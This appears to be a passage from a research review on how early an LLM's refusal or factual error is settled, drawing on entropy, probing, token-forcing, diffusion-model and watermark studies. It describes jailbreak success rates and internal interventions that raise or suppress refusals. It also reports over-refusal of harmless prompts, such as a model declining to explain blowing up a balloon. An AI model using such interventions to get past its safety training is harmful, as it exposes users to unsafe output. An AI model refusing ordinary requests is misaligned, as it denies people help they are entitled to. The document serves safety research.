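*Safety Instincts* compared the entropy of refusals and harmful replies across 1,000 jailbreak attempts, which are prompts written to get around safety training. Refusals had the lower average entropy per token in all four models. The gap was widest in Llama-3.1-8B, where the means were 0.48 for refusals and 1.16 for harmful replies, and narrowest in Qwen2.5-7B, where they were 0.65 and 1.02. It was present from the first token. Entropy was lowest for tokens that named a danger and highest for those that signalled willingness to help.

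The two groups overlap considerably, with gaps of 0.58 to 1.02 standard deviations. If entropy were normally distributed in both groups, a harmful reply would have higher entropy than a refusal in 66 to 76 per cent of random pairs.

Refusals aren't especially certain compared with other text, either. Their mean entropies ranged from 0.48 to 0.91 across the four models, while more than half of the tokens in the Qwen3-8B mathematics data were below 0.01. The comparison is rough because the models and perhaps the units differ, and because a few uncertain positions can raise a mean. Still, a gate that protects every token below some entropy threshold wouldn't particularly tend to protect refusals.

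The comparison also doesn't establish the cause, because jailbreak prompts are often long and strange, and the ones that succeed may make any reply less predictable. *Refuse without Refusal* comes closer to isolating the cause because it varied only the form of the safety examples used in training. Kim and Kim fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals. In one version, each refusal began with a stock statement and then gave reasons, and in another it gave only the reasons. Training on the stock statements lowered Llama-3.1-8B's first-token entropy both on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Part of a refusal's low entropy therefore comes from the wording developers choose to train on.

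The more certain model, trained with the stock statement, refused more harmless questions. It answered only 39 per cent of the harmless but risky-sounding questions in XSTest, a test of over-refusal, while the model trained on reasons alone answered 71 per cent. It also refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. Both models complied with 2 per cent of the harmful requests in one benchmark. In another, the model trained with the stock statement complied with 2 per cent and the other model with 6 per cent.

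The position of the statement mattered too. When Kim and Kim moved the statement to the end of the training examples, the XSTest figure rose from 39 to 60 per cent. When they put "Thank you for asking!" in front of the reasons, the model answered only 44 per cent, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. A fixed opening seems to make a model more likely to react to alarming words in the prompt, whatever the opening says. Low entropy at the first token therefore doesn't show that a refusal is right, and a gate that protects confident openings would preserve mistaken refusals as well as correct ones.

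### Borderline prompts

When a model is about as likely to refuse a prompt as to answer it, a first token that settles the outcome can't have low entropy. If the model refuses half the time and the first token always shows which way the reply will go, that token's entropy must be at least 0.693 nats, the entropy of a fair coin toss. That would place it among the most uncertain fifth of tokens in the Qwen3-8B data, if those figures are in nats. If the model refuses 99 per cent of the time, the minimum falls to 0.056 nats. The claim that the first token has low entropy can therefore hold for plainly harmful requests and fail for borderline ones, even if that token settles the outcome in both.

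*The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested each prompt with five random seeds at each temperature. Models refused most prompts every time, but a smaller group of borderline prompts produced a mixture of refusals and answers. Even at temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference, 5 to 12 per cent of prompts changed outcome, depending on the model. The paper attributes this partly to rounding in the graphics processors and partly to an inconsistent judge, which accounted for at least 9 of the 81 changes in Qwen 2.5. Rounding errors are tiny and can alter a greedy reply only where two tokens have almost equal probabilities. The changes not caused by the judge therefore suggest that such a near-tie occurred at one or more positions in the reply, though not necessarily the first.

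A weak intervention should do most of its harm on prompts like these. In the earlier calculation, a bonus of 0.5 to every rival token lowered a probability of 0.5 by about twenty times as much as it lowered a probability of 0.99. A benchmark of blatantly harmful requests could therefore show almost no damage from an intervention that reverses many refusals on borderline prompts. The damage a study reports will depend heavily on how many borderline prompts it includes.

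The first token is also less uniform for harmless requests. *SDialog* found that the most likely first token, "Here", had an average probability of only 0.26. The model could still be confident on each request, because being sure of "Here" for one and "The" for another would also spread out the average.

### Evidence that the outcome is settled before the first word

The strongest argument against the importance of the opening is that whether the model refuses may already be settled while it reads the prompt. This is partly true by construction in an ordinary chat model. The model calculates the probabilities of first tokens such as "I" and "The" from its internal state at the end of the prompt, so whatever separates a refusal from an answer at the first token must already be present in that state. Reasoning models allow a better test of timing because they write a long passage of thinking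 before the reply that contains the refusal.

Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict refusals from the model's internal state at the first thinking token. On prompts it hadn't seen in training, its balanced accuracy was 76 to 88 per cent, where chance is 50. Its AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95 when harmful and harmless prompts were tested separately, and 0.90 to 0.97 when they were combined, which makes the task easier. A classifier given only the text of the first thinking token scored between 0.50 and 0.60 on the combined set.

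Probes at 20 points along the prompt did poorly until the last few positions, where their accuracy jumped. Between the user's message and the reply, the software inserts control tokens that mark where one ends and the other begins. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) places the refusal decision at one of these tokens in four open models, OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The internal state at that token varied in only about 9 to 15 independent directions, compared with more than 33 at the words of the request in the three models for which the paper reports both. Information about the request has to pass through these few directions before the reply begins.

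Reblitz-Richardson ran a causal test on OLMo-3, because a narrow channel doesn't prove that the decision happens there. The test copied parts of the model's internal state between matched requests, in 42 pairs, and measured how much its refusal signal and moral judgement changed. Copying only the part that encodes moral content reproduced 66 per cent of the full effect on moral judgement but 24 per cent of the effect on refusal. Copying a single direction that represents harm reproduced about as much of the effect on refusal. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore seems to depend more on a narrow signal of harm than on a broad moral assessment. But the test measured an internal signal instead of finished replies, and OLMo-3 refused only about 17 per cent of even the most severe requests in one set, so there was little refusal behaviour to explain.

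In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, adding harmful content to the model's internal state at layer 16 moved the signal towards refusal by 0.14 (95 per cent interval 0.09 to 0.21), but removing it there had no measurable effect. Removing it below layer 15 did have an effect. The decision to refuse or comply therefore seems to form partway through Llama's layers, within the calculation at a single token.

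Other studies also find that refusals take shape across the layers. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* translated the state at each layer into a provisional next-token prediction and found that refusal built up gradually in all three subject areas. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* applied a similar method to 17 refusals. "Sorry" was not the top prediction for any of them at layer 18, but it was for all of them by layer 23.

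A signal in a model's internal state that predicts refusal can reflect the same calculation that selects the reply's first word. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used a probe to find a direction in Qwen3-1.7B's internal state that predicted refusals, then passed that direction through the layer that produces the logits. The ten tokens it promoted most were all forms of "as", and the eleventh was "there", the model's second most common refusal opening. The probe had largely detected that the model was about to write a particular word. The internal state also carried information that the question's wording didn't, giving the probe a margin of 9.6 percentage points over the wording alone.

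### What can be read and what causes the outcome

A probe can predict refusals across thousands of prompts without locating a decision or showing that any one prompt's outcome is fixed. Much of its accuracy could come from differences between prompts, since a request for bomb-making instructions leads to refusal more reliably than one about a borderline medical topic. To show that an outcome is fixed, researchers need to hold the prompt constant and change something else.

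*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested four reasoning models on 1,946 prompts, some plainly harmful and some borderline. For each prompt, each model wrote five passages of thinking, then five replies from each passage. An automated scorer rated every reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If the prompt alone determined the score, replies from different passages would vary no more than replies from the same passage. In all four models, fixing the passage reduced the variation for many prompts. In GPT-OSS-20B the average standard deviation fell to 0.003, so the thinking almost completely determined whether the model complied.

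For 32 prompts where different thinking had led to opposite results, the researchers then used resampling to find where the outcome settled. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often settled it. Two first sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98 over 15 continuations each. A second model trained on the same teacher's output responded in broadly the same way. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually. The researchers chose these prompts because their outcomes varied, so the results show that the thinking can decide whether a model refuses, but not how often it does.

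Ri and colleagues generated 32 replies per prompt with thinking turned on and 32 with it off. The majority outcome, refusal or compliance, was the same in both settings for 70 to 97 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. They also cut passages of thinking short and generated eight replies from each cut. After the first 20 per cent of the thinking, replies from the same prefix almost always agreed, with variation equivalent to a split of about 95 to 5. This doesn't show that the outcome was fixed before the first word, because the first fifth of a long passage can contain many sentences, including the opening sentence that mattered so much in the DeepSeek model. The stance in the thinking also switched between refusal and compliance in 15 to 34 per cent of passages, but 71 to 92 per cent of those switches had no significant effect on the reply.

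The two studies are compatible. On most prompts, the internal state at the end of the prompt predicts the outcome well, and later text seldom changes it. On a minority, probably concentrated near the boundary between refusing and complying, the same prompt can lead to either outcome, and the early sentences of the thinking determine which. Reblitz-Richardson's results for GPT-OSS-20B fit this account. Reasoning text that presented a harmless request as harmful led to refusal in all 7 cases tested, and text of the opposite kind reversed 6 of 10 refusals, or 5 of 10 when the test was repeated. These samples are tiny, but they show that the outcome can still change after the prompt ends.

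Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, forced a change at the first thinking token. They compared models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which had learned to reason by imitating a larger model, with standard chat models of the same lineage. Both kinds of model showed a partly similar refusal signal while processing harmful prompts, but the signal fell sharply in the reasoning models at the first generated token. The gap widened in all three pairs tested, by 20 to 189 per cent on the study's normalised scale.

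The reasoning models nearly always began their thinking with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when they went on to refuse. Yang and colleagues replaced that word with "Safety" and let the model continue. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, unsafe replies fell from 49.2 to 20.1 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37.4 to 4.5 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter one. A full eight-token sentence about safety worked slightly less well in both. A similar sentence also raised errors on XSTest from 5 to 22 per cent in the larger model, so part of the gain came from a general shift towards refusing.

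This is the clearest example so far of a low-entropy position with high stakes. The model is nearly certain to write a word like "Okay", and that word doesn't indicate the outcome, but replacing it with a different word changes the outcome in a large share of cases. The forking experiments would not have detected this effect because they test only alternatives with a probability of at least 5 per cent. Ordinary interventions may still do little damage here, since a watermark or a modest rise in temperature would hardly ever produce "Safety" at that position, and exchanging "Okay" for "Alright" may have no effect.

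Yang and colleagues also trained an artificial token to improve safety. Placed at the end of the prompt, just before the thinking, it cut unsafe replies on StrongREJECT to 2.2 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter model. When they trained the token in the same way for the start of the prompt, the rate was 41.9 per cent, no better than with no token. The start of the reply is therefore a good place to influence a refusal, which fits the sharp rise that Ri and colleagues saw in their probes.

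A model can also hold information that its reply is harmful without that information affecting the text. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the control tokens that normally introduce a reply and inserted them deep inside one. The internal state at those tokens separated harmful from harmless content, more clearly as the reply grew longer. The two were hard to tell apart in the state at the last token the model had written, which is the state it uses to predict the next word.

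### Diffusion models separate order from position

In the models covered so far, the first tokens of the reply are also the first ones the model chooses, so their influence could come from their position or from being chosen first. Diffusion language models make it possible to separate the two. They start with a reply of all blanks and fill it in over a series of denoising steps. At each step, the model predicts a token for every blank and keeps some of the predictions, which can be anywhere in the reply.

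Wang, Shi and colleagues studied two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, in *Beyond Token Positions* (2026). LLaDA opened more than 97 per cent of its safe replies to StrongREJECT prompts with the usual kind of apology. The words "sorry" and "can't" most often became the leading predictions in the first 8 per cent of denoising steps, at positions in roughly the first 2 to 8 per cent of the reply.

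To separate order from position, the researchers fixed the sentence "I'm sorry, I can't help you." before the first step and varied its position in the reply. The table shows the share of unsafe replies from the base models, which had no safety training.

| Where the refusal sentence stood | LLaDA-8B base | Dream-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 86.3% | 66.5% |
| 1% of the way through | 7.7% | 10.9% |
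| 12.5% | 16.6% | 24.6% |
| 25% | 35.1% | 35.8% |
| 50% | 35.5% | 48.6% |
| 75% | 41.9% | 60.4% |

A refusal fixed early in generation has an effect even when it appears late in the reply, which is impossible in a model that writes from left to right. Its position still matters a great deal. Placed three-quarters of the way through the reply, the refusal halved LLaDA's unsafe replies but lowered Dream's by only 6 percentage points. The judge may have been more likely to rate a reply as safe if it contained a refusal anywhere, which would make the late placements look more effective than they were.

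A second experiment varied the timing. If "sorry" or "can't" was the top prediction for a position at a chosen step, the researchers fixed it there immediately. In the base models, this reduced unsafe replies when done in the first few steps, but the benefit gradually disappeared after the eighth. By then, other tokens had presumably determined that the reply would be of a different kind.

Refusal words appeared even when the model went on to answer. In 98 per cent of LLaDA's unsafe replies, the researchers detected a refusal signal at some step, but the model committed a refusal token to the text in only 4 per cent. In its safe replies, the signal lasted about three times as long, and the model committed a refusal token 98 per cent of the time. Dream showed the same pattern. As with the probes, a refusal signal inside the model predicted the result poorly unless it reached the text.

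### Newer models and partial answers

Most of the direct evidence for shallow alignment comes from open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters that either refuse or comply. Researchers still treat the pattern as current. *ShallowDefend* (2026) builds on it with a training method that moves the refusal decision to a later token, and *SAVeR²* (2026) reports training that spreads the divergence from the base model across the whole reply. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), however, finds the evidence compatible with shallow alignment in selected models and settings, but not enough to show that safety training affects only style or that safety as a whole is a removable filter.

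Some newer training methods teach a model to decide later in the text. In deliberative alignment, a model learns to reason about a written safety policy before it replies. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) uses a template that instructs the model to quote the relevant policy, analyse its proposed answer and then choose between refusing, complying and giving a safe partial answer. GPT-OSS-20B had this kind of training, and it was the model whose outcomes settled gradually during its thinking on the most variable prompts. This suggests that the training makes the decision less shallow, though the models compared also differ in many other ways. Ri and colleagues could still predict GPT-OSS-20B's outcomes from the first thinking token, with an AUROC of 0.94 on the combined prompts.

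OpenAI's safe-completion training, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), penalises unsafe content according to its severity and rewards any help that stays within safe limits. The paper reports that GPT-5, which had this training, was safer than the earlier o3 on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, had less severe failures and gave more helpful replies. A partial answer may explain the general principles of a dangerous process but leave out the quantities. The choice that makes the reply safe could then come in the middle, where a quantity would otherwise appear, and the first token might reveal very little.

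Safe partial answers were still uncommon in one test from October 2025. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) tested models that accept both images and text on requests for which a safe partial answer was the best reply. The GPT-5 family did best, but gave one only 7.9 per cent of the time on average. Qwen models did so 3 to 4 per cent of the time. *DUAL-Bench* concludes that larger models still mostly either refused or complied, so the opening of a reply could still decide between the two. Like OpenAI's comparisons, its scores describe whole replies, so they can't show at which token a partial answer becomes safe.

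In small-scale work, Kim and Kim trained models on reasons alone. These models declined harmful requests by explaining the danger, with no stock statement, and stayed about as safe on most benchmarks. Their first tokens had higher entropy than those of the models with stock openings. If developers use more of this training, a gate that depends on confident refusal openings will detect fewer refusals, and protecting the first few tokens will preserve less of the model's safe behaviour.

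## Where a factual answer goes wrong

A stock refusal is decided in its opening words, but a factual answer can be decided anywhere in a reply, depending on where the name, date or number appears. In experiments with short questions, most errors occur at the first token of the answer itself. Entropy at that token is close to zero for facts that a model recalls reliably, which is consistent with the low-entropy claim, but for many other facts it is among the highest in the reply.

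### The commitment step

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "commitment step" for the position where a model begins to write its answer. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Myanmar and the model replies "The capital of Myanmar is Naypyidaw". The entropies below are illustrative but follow the pattern the study shows for a real reply.

| Token | Entropy (nats) | What the model is choosing between |
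|---|---|---|
| The | 0.67 | A full sentence or the name alone |
| capital | 0.02 | Almost nothing |
| of | 0.00 | Almost nothing |
| Myanmar | 0.01 | Almost nothing |
| is | 0.03 | Almost nothing |
| Nay | 0.54 | Naypyidaw or Yangon, the largest city |
| py, id, aw | 0.00 each | Almost nothing |

The values are near zero except for spikes at "The" and "Nay". The split at "The" is 60–40, but it affects only the form of the reply, and either choice can lead to a right answer. The split at "Nay" is 77–23, and this is where the model commits to an answer, because the remaining tokens only finish the name.

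A gate that selected the highest-entropy token would choose the wrong one here. Yeom and colleagues found that this is common in 500 sentence-length answers from Qwen3.5-9B. On average, entropy peaked at the commitment step, but that step was the most uncertain token in only 20 per cent of replies. The most uncertain token was within one token of the commitment step in 32 per cent.

### Right answers that lose

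When asked for a short answer, instruction-tuned models usually give it immediately, so the commitment step is the first token of the reply. Yeom and colleagues could therefore measure the right answer's probability at that step. An answer can have several names that start with different tokens, so they added up the probabilities of every token that could begin a name listed as correct.

In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The tokens that could begin a right answer had a total probability of 0.501, split mainly among "Saint" (0.244), "C" (0.131) and "St" (0.115). Greedy decoding chose "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, because it was the most probable single token at 0.312. Sampling at temperature 1 would have begun a right answer about half the time.

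Yeom and colleagues call an error a commitment failure if the right answer had a probability of at least 0.2 at this step. They tested nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 3,000 questions each. Commitment failures made up 16 per cent of errors in the smallest models, 41 per cent in the largest Qwen model and 47 per cent in the largest Llama model.

In about 20 per cent of commitment failures, the first token was wrong. In the other 80 per cent, it fitted the right answer but the continuation diverged, as when a model wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". These proportions don't hold for factual errors in general. In 73 per cent of the nine models' roughly 20,000 errors, the right answer had a probability below 0.2. Another 21 per cent diverged after a fitting first token, and 6 per cent began with a wrong token even though the right answer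 had substantial probability.

The 80 per cent figure may also be too high because of how the study graded answers. The study marked an answer wrong if it matched none of the listed names, and Llama-3.1-70B scored only 44.7 per cent. *On the Tip of the Tongue*, which has mostly the same authors, used a language model as the judge, and the same Llama model scored 91 per cent on TriviaQA and 54 per cent on NQ-Open, the two datasets that Yeom and colleagues used. The prompts differed, but matching against a list cannot distinguish a correct answer in unlisted wording from one that began correctly and then went wrong. Across the 16 models in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, the most probable first token matched the main listed answer in only 7.4 per cent of errors, so the first token is probably wrong in most factual errors.

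Later tokens can still be decisive. In the two largest instruction-tuned models, 77 and 83 per cent of diverging answers still matched a correct name at the second token, as "George Washington Carver" does when the answer is George Washington. The average entropy at that token was 0.05 and 0.10. Yeom and colleagues conclude that the model had already committed to the wrong phrase, but "Washington" is still correct, and they don't report the entropy at "Carver", where the answer goes wrong. When the second token was itself the mistake, its average entropy was 0.43 and 0.59 in these two models and 3.19 in the smallest Qwen.

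If the first token is the mistake, a commitment failure cannot have near-zero entropy. By definition, the right answer has a probability of at least 0.2, so the wrong token has at most 0.8 and the entropy is at least 0.50 nats. In instruction-tuned models, the average probability of the winning wrong token rose with model size, from 0.31 to 0.57 in Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.49 in Llama. In the base models it stayed near 0.30. Larger instruction-tuned models therefore make these mistakes more confidently, though other tokens still hold much of the probability.

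One possible repair is to add up the probabilities of tokens that begin the same answer before choosing between answers. In the two largest base models, this corrected about 6 per cent of the failures in which the first token was wrong. It corrected only about 2 per cent in the instruction-tuned versions, because the right answer's probability was already concentrated on one token and another answer was still more probable.

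### True and false answers to the same prompt

Comparing answers to different questions can confuse the difficulty of a question with the effect of a token. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026), Akarlar avoided this by running each of 61 prompts 20 times on Qwen2.5-1.5B at temperature 0.7. For 27 prompts, the model gave at least two true and two false completions. For example, it completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" correctly 3 times and incorrectly 17 times.

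The next-token distribution is identical in every run until the model generates its first token. For 23 of the 25 prompts analysed, the distributions for true and false runs differed sharply once the prefix included that token. For the other two, both arithmetic problems, the difference appeared one token later.

For the Myanmar prompt, which stops just before the answer, this is good evidence that the first token determines the outcome. The evidence is weaker for the other prompts. Only four of the 27 were plain factual prompts, and 13 contained a false premise, such as a claim that the Amazon flows through Europe. Two groups of true replies would also have different distributions after the first token if they opened with different words.

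Akarlar then tried to change the outcome by activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another. The patch covered one layer at the first generated token, and the model generated the remaining tokens without patching. Each result comes from 24 trials, three on each of eight prompts.

| What Akarlar did | Result |
|---|---|
| Copied the state of a false run into a true run | 87.5% became false (best layer) |
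| Copied the state of a true run into a false run | 33.3% became true (best layer) |

Three controls show how often a true answer appeared without a matching correction. Copying the state of a true run from a different prompt produced a true answer in 12.5 per cent of trials, as did copying the state of another false run. Simply rerunning the prompt did so in 10.4 per cent.

Corrupting an answer was also easier than correcting one, with average success rates across the model's 28 layers of 68.5 and 16.0 per cent respectively. Akarlar compares false answers to a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

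The size of this asymmetry is uncertain. Akarlar picked the best of 28 layers after seeing the results, and the 87.5 per cent success rate fell to about 58 to 67 per cent in repeats of the same patch elsewhere in the study. The controls also apply only to correction. Since a fresh run was right only 10.4 per cent of the time, any disturbance that made the model answer afresh would turn most true answers false. A fair test would patch unrelated states into true runs as well, or use prompts that the model gets right half the time.

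Correction may have been difficult because the patch changed the model's internal state but left the wrong first token in the prefix, where it influenced every later prediction. Patching four tokens in a row instead of one raised the correction rate at layer 20 from 12.5 to 33.3 per cent. A single-token repair is therefore likely to fail if it comes after the commitment step and leaves the wrong token in place.

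Akarlar also trained a probe to predict how often each prompt would lead to a false answer, using the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. Its predictions correlated with the actual rates at 0.78, but within each category of prompt the correlation was not statistically significant. The probe had mostly distinguished between kinds of prompt, such as those about invented theories and those about real capitals. This is weaker evidence of an early decision than the probes provide for refusals.

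### Supplying the right first token

*On the Tip of the Tongue* gave each of 16 models the first token of the right answer and let the model continue greedily. On answers of at least two tokens, this corrected 22 to 49 per cent of errors, and at least 40 per cent in all but the three weakest models. It also turned some right answers wrong, and the share ranged from 4 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B to 37 per cent in the smallest Gemma model.

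The right token could work only as a hint. Someone who knows that an Olympic host city starts with "P" may guess Paris without remembering the fact. To test this, the study paired questions with the same type of answer and gave the model each question with its own right token and with its partner's. It used only questions where the right token was outside the model's likely candidates, and compared pairs in which the two tokens had similar probabilities beforehand. In four models, the continuation had lower entropy after the right token in 60 to 67 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the token were only a hint.

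A comparison with step-by-step reasoning also suggests that the models had stored many of these facts. The study let two Llama models reason through each question 16 times without a hint. Supplying the right first token corrected about 60 per cent of the errors on questions that at least one of those attempts answered correctly, but only 27 to 34 per cent of the rest.

These results show that one token can change the outcome in a large share of factual errors, but they don't provide a practical fix, because the experimenter has to already know the correct answer. Even then, half or more of the errors remained.

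### Entropy at the start of a false statement

In longer text, the first token of a false statement is often easier to tell apart from true text than the tokens that follow it. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) studied answers that three Llama-2 models and one Mistral model wrote from supplied documents, using a dataset that marks the false spans in each answer. Entropy separated the first token of a false span from true tokens with an AUROC of nearly 0.8, but was barely better than chance for later tokens in the span. The median false span was six to eight tokens long, so most of the tokens in a typical false statement were about as predictable as true text.

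Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropogram-Guided Visual Realignment Decoding*, found a similar spike in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They compared 763 false replies with 465 correct ones. Entropy rose by an average of 0.245 from the token before at the first false token, compared with 0.012 at randomly chosen positions in correct replies.

The false replies also had longer stretches of low entropy. The longest in each reply averaged 21.4 tokens, compared with 17.6 in correct replies. Longer replies have more room for long stretches, which could explain part of this difference. In another sample of 2,000 questions, however, wrong replies had lower average entropy than right ones throughout. A detector that relied on average entropy would tend to rate this model's wrong replies as safer.

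An average can also obscure a single high-entropy token. If one token in a 50-token reply has an entropy of 2 nats and the rest have 0.02, the average is only 0.06. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a reply's average entropy with its maximum, after converting each to a percentile of the token entropies found in true replies. The proof that this method works assumes that false replies have a higher average and maximum entropy than true ones, so it does not guarantee that the method will detect errors like those of Deng and colleagues' model.

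Both studies of false spans compare the start of a false statement with ordinary positions in true text, which include word endings and grammatical words. This comparison is weak because the start of a true name may also have high entropy, as in the Myanmar example. A fairer test would compare the first tokens of true answers with those of false ones.

### Predicting errors from the first token

In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) made that comparison with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA. They skipped any opening punctuation or label such as "Answer:" and calculated entropy from the 100 most probable candidates for the first token of the answer itself. The AUROC was 0.875 on PopQA and 0.764 on TriviaQA. The average was 0.820, so in a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one had the higher entropy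 82 per cent of the time.

Entropy at the first token of the answer predicted errors at least as well as methods that take more compute. Generating ten more answers and checking whether they had the same meaning gave an average AUROC of 0.793, and asking the model to rate its own confidence gave 0.700. *On the Tip of the Tongue* found a wider range of AUROCs across its 16 models, from 0.63 to 0.83. In Llama-3.1-8B, entropy at the second and third tokens predicted errors much worse than entropy at the first.

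High entropy at the commitment step is a useful warning that an answer may be wrong, but Gabriel and Wang don't expect it to reliably identify confident falsehoods.

### Known facts, guesses and confident errors

The claim that factual tokens have low entropy is right for most of the tokens that complete a name, and for between a third and a half of the first tokens of answers in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. For each of 13,635 questions, the study counted how many candidate first tokens it took to cover 95 per cent of the probability. One token was enough for 35 per cent of questions in Llama-3.1-8B and 51 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B. For the other questions, the first token's entropy must have been at least 0.2 nats.

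The study also measured how much accuracy changed when it supplied the right first token. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| First tokens needed to cover 95% | Right token among them: 8B | Right token among them: 70B | Right token missing: 8B | Right token missing: 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.0 | +5.2 | +2.0 |
| 2 | +8.7 | +9.4 | +16.7 | +14.0 |
| 9 or more | +34.9 | +32.1 | +21.8 | +23.1 |

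A fact is known when the right token has nearly all the probability. Known facts made up about 24 per cent of questions for the 8B model and 37 per cent for the 70B. Supplying the right token has no effect on these questions because the model would have written it anyway, but replacing it can greatly reduce accuracy. Llama-3.1-70B normally answers 91 per cent of TriviaQA questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 41 per cent with a random first token and rose to 95 per cent with the right first token supplied, so the average stakes at this position were at least 0.54.

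Known facts therefore fit the low-entropy claim in that a wrong token there badly damages the answer. But as calculated earlier, only a strong intervention is likely to produce one. Even a random token doesn't always make the answer wrong, since a model sometimes gives the right name later in the reply.

When a model guesses, it spreads probability over several possible answers, and a disturbance can help or harm. In 22 per cent of errors, the right first token was the model's second to fifth choice, and supplying it corrected 66 per cent of those errors. An intervention that doesn't depend on the answer should favour that token only by chance. Supplying instead the most probable token that didn't begin the listed answer lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points in the two Llama models. This drop understates the harm of a wrong token, because in some questions that token was already the model's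 first choice, so supplying it didn't change the answer.

Under greedy decoding, random changes to a model's guesses should lower accuracy on balance. Yeom and colleagues found that the probability on the right answer matched accuracy fairly well, so a model's first choice should be right more often than its second. Some errors will still turn into right answers, as could happen with Saint Basil's Cathedral, so many answers can change in both directions while accuracy falls only slightly. A weak intervention changes the most outcomes among guesses, as it does among borderline refusals.

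A confident error puts nearly all the probability on a wrong token. The closest match in the table is the group where one token was enough but that token didn't begin the listed answer, which was about 11 per cent of questions for the 8B model and 14 per cent for the 70B. Some of these answers were correct but in a different form, so confident errors at the first token are less common than these percentages. Yeom and colleagues cite work by Simhi and colleagues that found such errors even where the model demonstrably had the correct knowledge.

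A weak intervention leaves a confident error unchanged, and a strong one usually replaces it with another wrong answer. Neither lowers accuracy, because the answer was already wrong. Even supplying the right token raised accuracy on these errors by only 5.2 points in the smaller model and 2.0 in the larger. Because confident errors also have low entropy, a gate that protects low-entropy tokens will preserve them along with known facts.

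The entropy of the text that follows doesn't reliably separate right first characters from wrong ones either. *On the Tip of the Tongue* had Llama-3.1-8B continue from 36 possible first characters. On questions where the model's own first character was wrong, the continuation from the right character had lower entropy than the median alternative in 83 per cent of cases, but lower than the continuation from the model's own character in only 40 per cent.

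## Watermarks as a test of entropy-based protection

A watermark disturbs a model at almost every token, regardless of the token's meaning, and the operator can set the strength of the disturbance. One design, SWEET, exempts low-entropy tokens, where the model is most certain. Comparing SWEET with a watermark that has no exemption directly tests whether these tokens are the ones that need protection. The exemption preserves much of a model's ability to write working programs, but it failed to protect facts copied from a supplied text.

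### The KGW watermark

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023) introduced the design now known as KGW. A secret key and the previous token seed a pseudorandom split of the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest. The watermark then adds a bonus δ to the logit of each green token.

Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists later and count the green tokens. If a text of T tokens contains G green ones, the detector calculates

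z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

In one example with γ = 0.25, a 36-token reply contained 28 green tokens, compared with the 9 expected by chance. The probability of that many green tokens in unmarked text is about 6 in 100 trillion. Flagging every text with z above 4 would wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts.

A simpler version of the design banned red tokens altogether. "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", but the ban would rule it out whenever it landed on the red list. With a bonus, a token that has nearly all the probability usually wins even when it is red, so KGW already gives low-entropy tokens some protection. *Optimizing watermarks for large language models* (2023) gives the size of the effect. If the green tokens together have probability Γ, the bonus raises it by

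Γ(1 − Γ)(e^δ − 1) / (1 − Γ + Γe^δ)

The increase is zero if either list holds all the probability. *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (2026) gives an equivalent formula, in which the bonus divides the odds of drawing a red token by e^δ.

These formulas describe a single split, but the split changes from one position to the next, so the table averages over all splits. It covers a right token with one rival, using γ = 0.25 and δ = 2.

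| Original probability of the right token | If it is red and its rival green | If it is green and its rival red | Average change over all splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.96 | −0.050 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.99 | −0.050 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.999 | −0.010 |

Each of the two mixed cases occurs in about 19 per cent of splits. In the rest, both tokens have the same colour and their probabilities don't change. When the two tokens are equally likely, the right token's gains and losses average out to zero. The right token loses most when the model favours it without being certain, as with "Nay" at 77 per cent in the Myanmar example. If errors matter equally at both tokens, KGW at this strength does about five times as much damage at "Nay" as at a token with probability 0.99.

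### SWEET and computer code

SWEET, a watermark for code by Lee and colleagues, adds the KGW bonus only at positions where the entropy is above a threshold. The detector recalculates the entropies and counts green tokens only at those positions. It therefore needs access to the model or a smaller related model, and works best with the original prompt.

In one programming problem, StarCoder's most probable token after "return" was "sum", which was correct. KGW put "sum" on the red list and "mean" on the green list, so the model wrote "mean" and the program failed. Lee and colleagues compared the two watermarks on several benchmarks. For each, they chose the settings that gave the most working programs while keeping the detector's AUROC at 0.9 or above. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed their tests.

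| Benchmark | No watermark | KGW | SWEET |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (Python) | 33.4 | 25.3 | 32.6 |
| MBPP (Python) | 37.8 | 24.2 | 33.2 |
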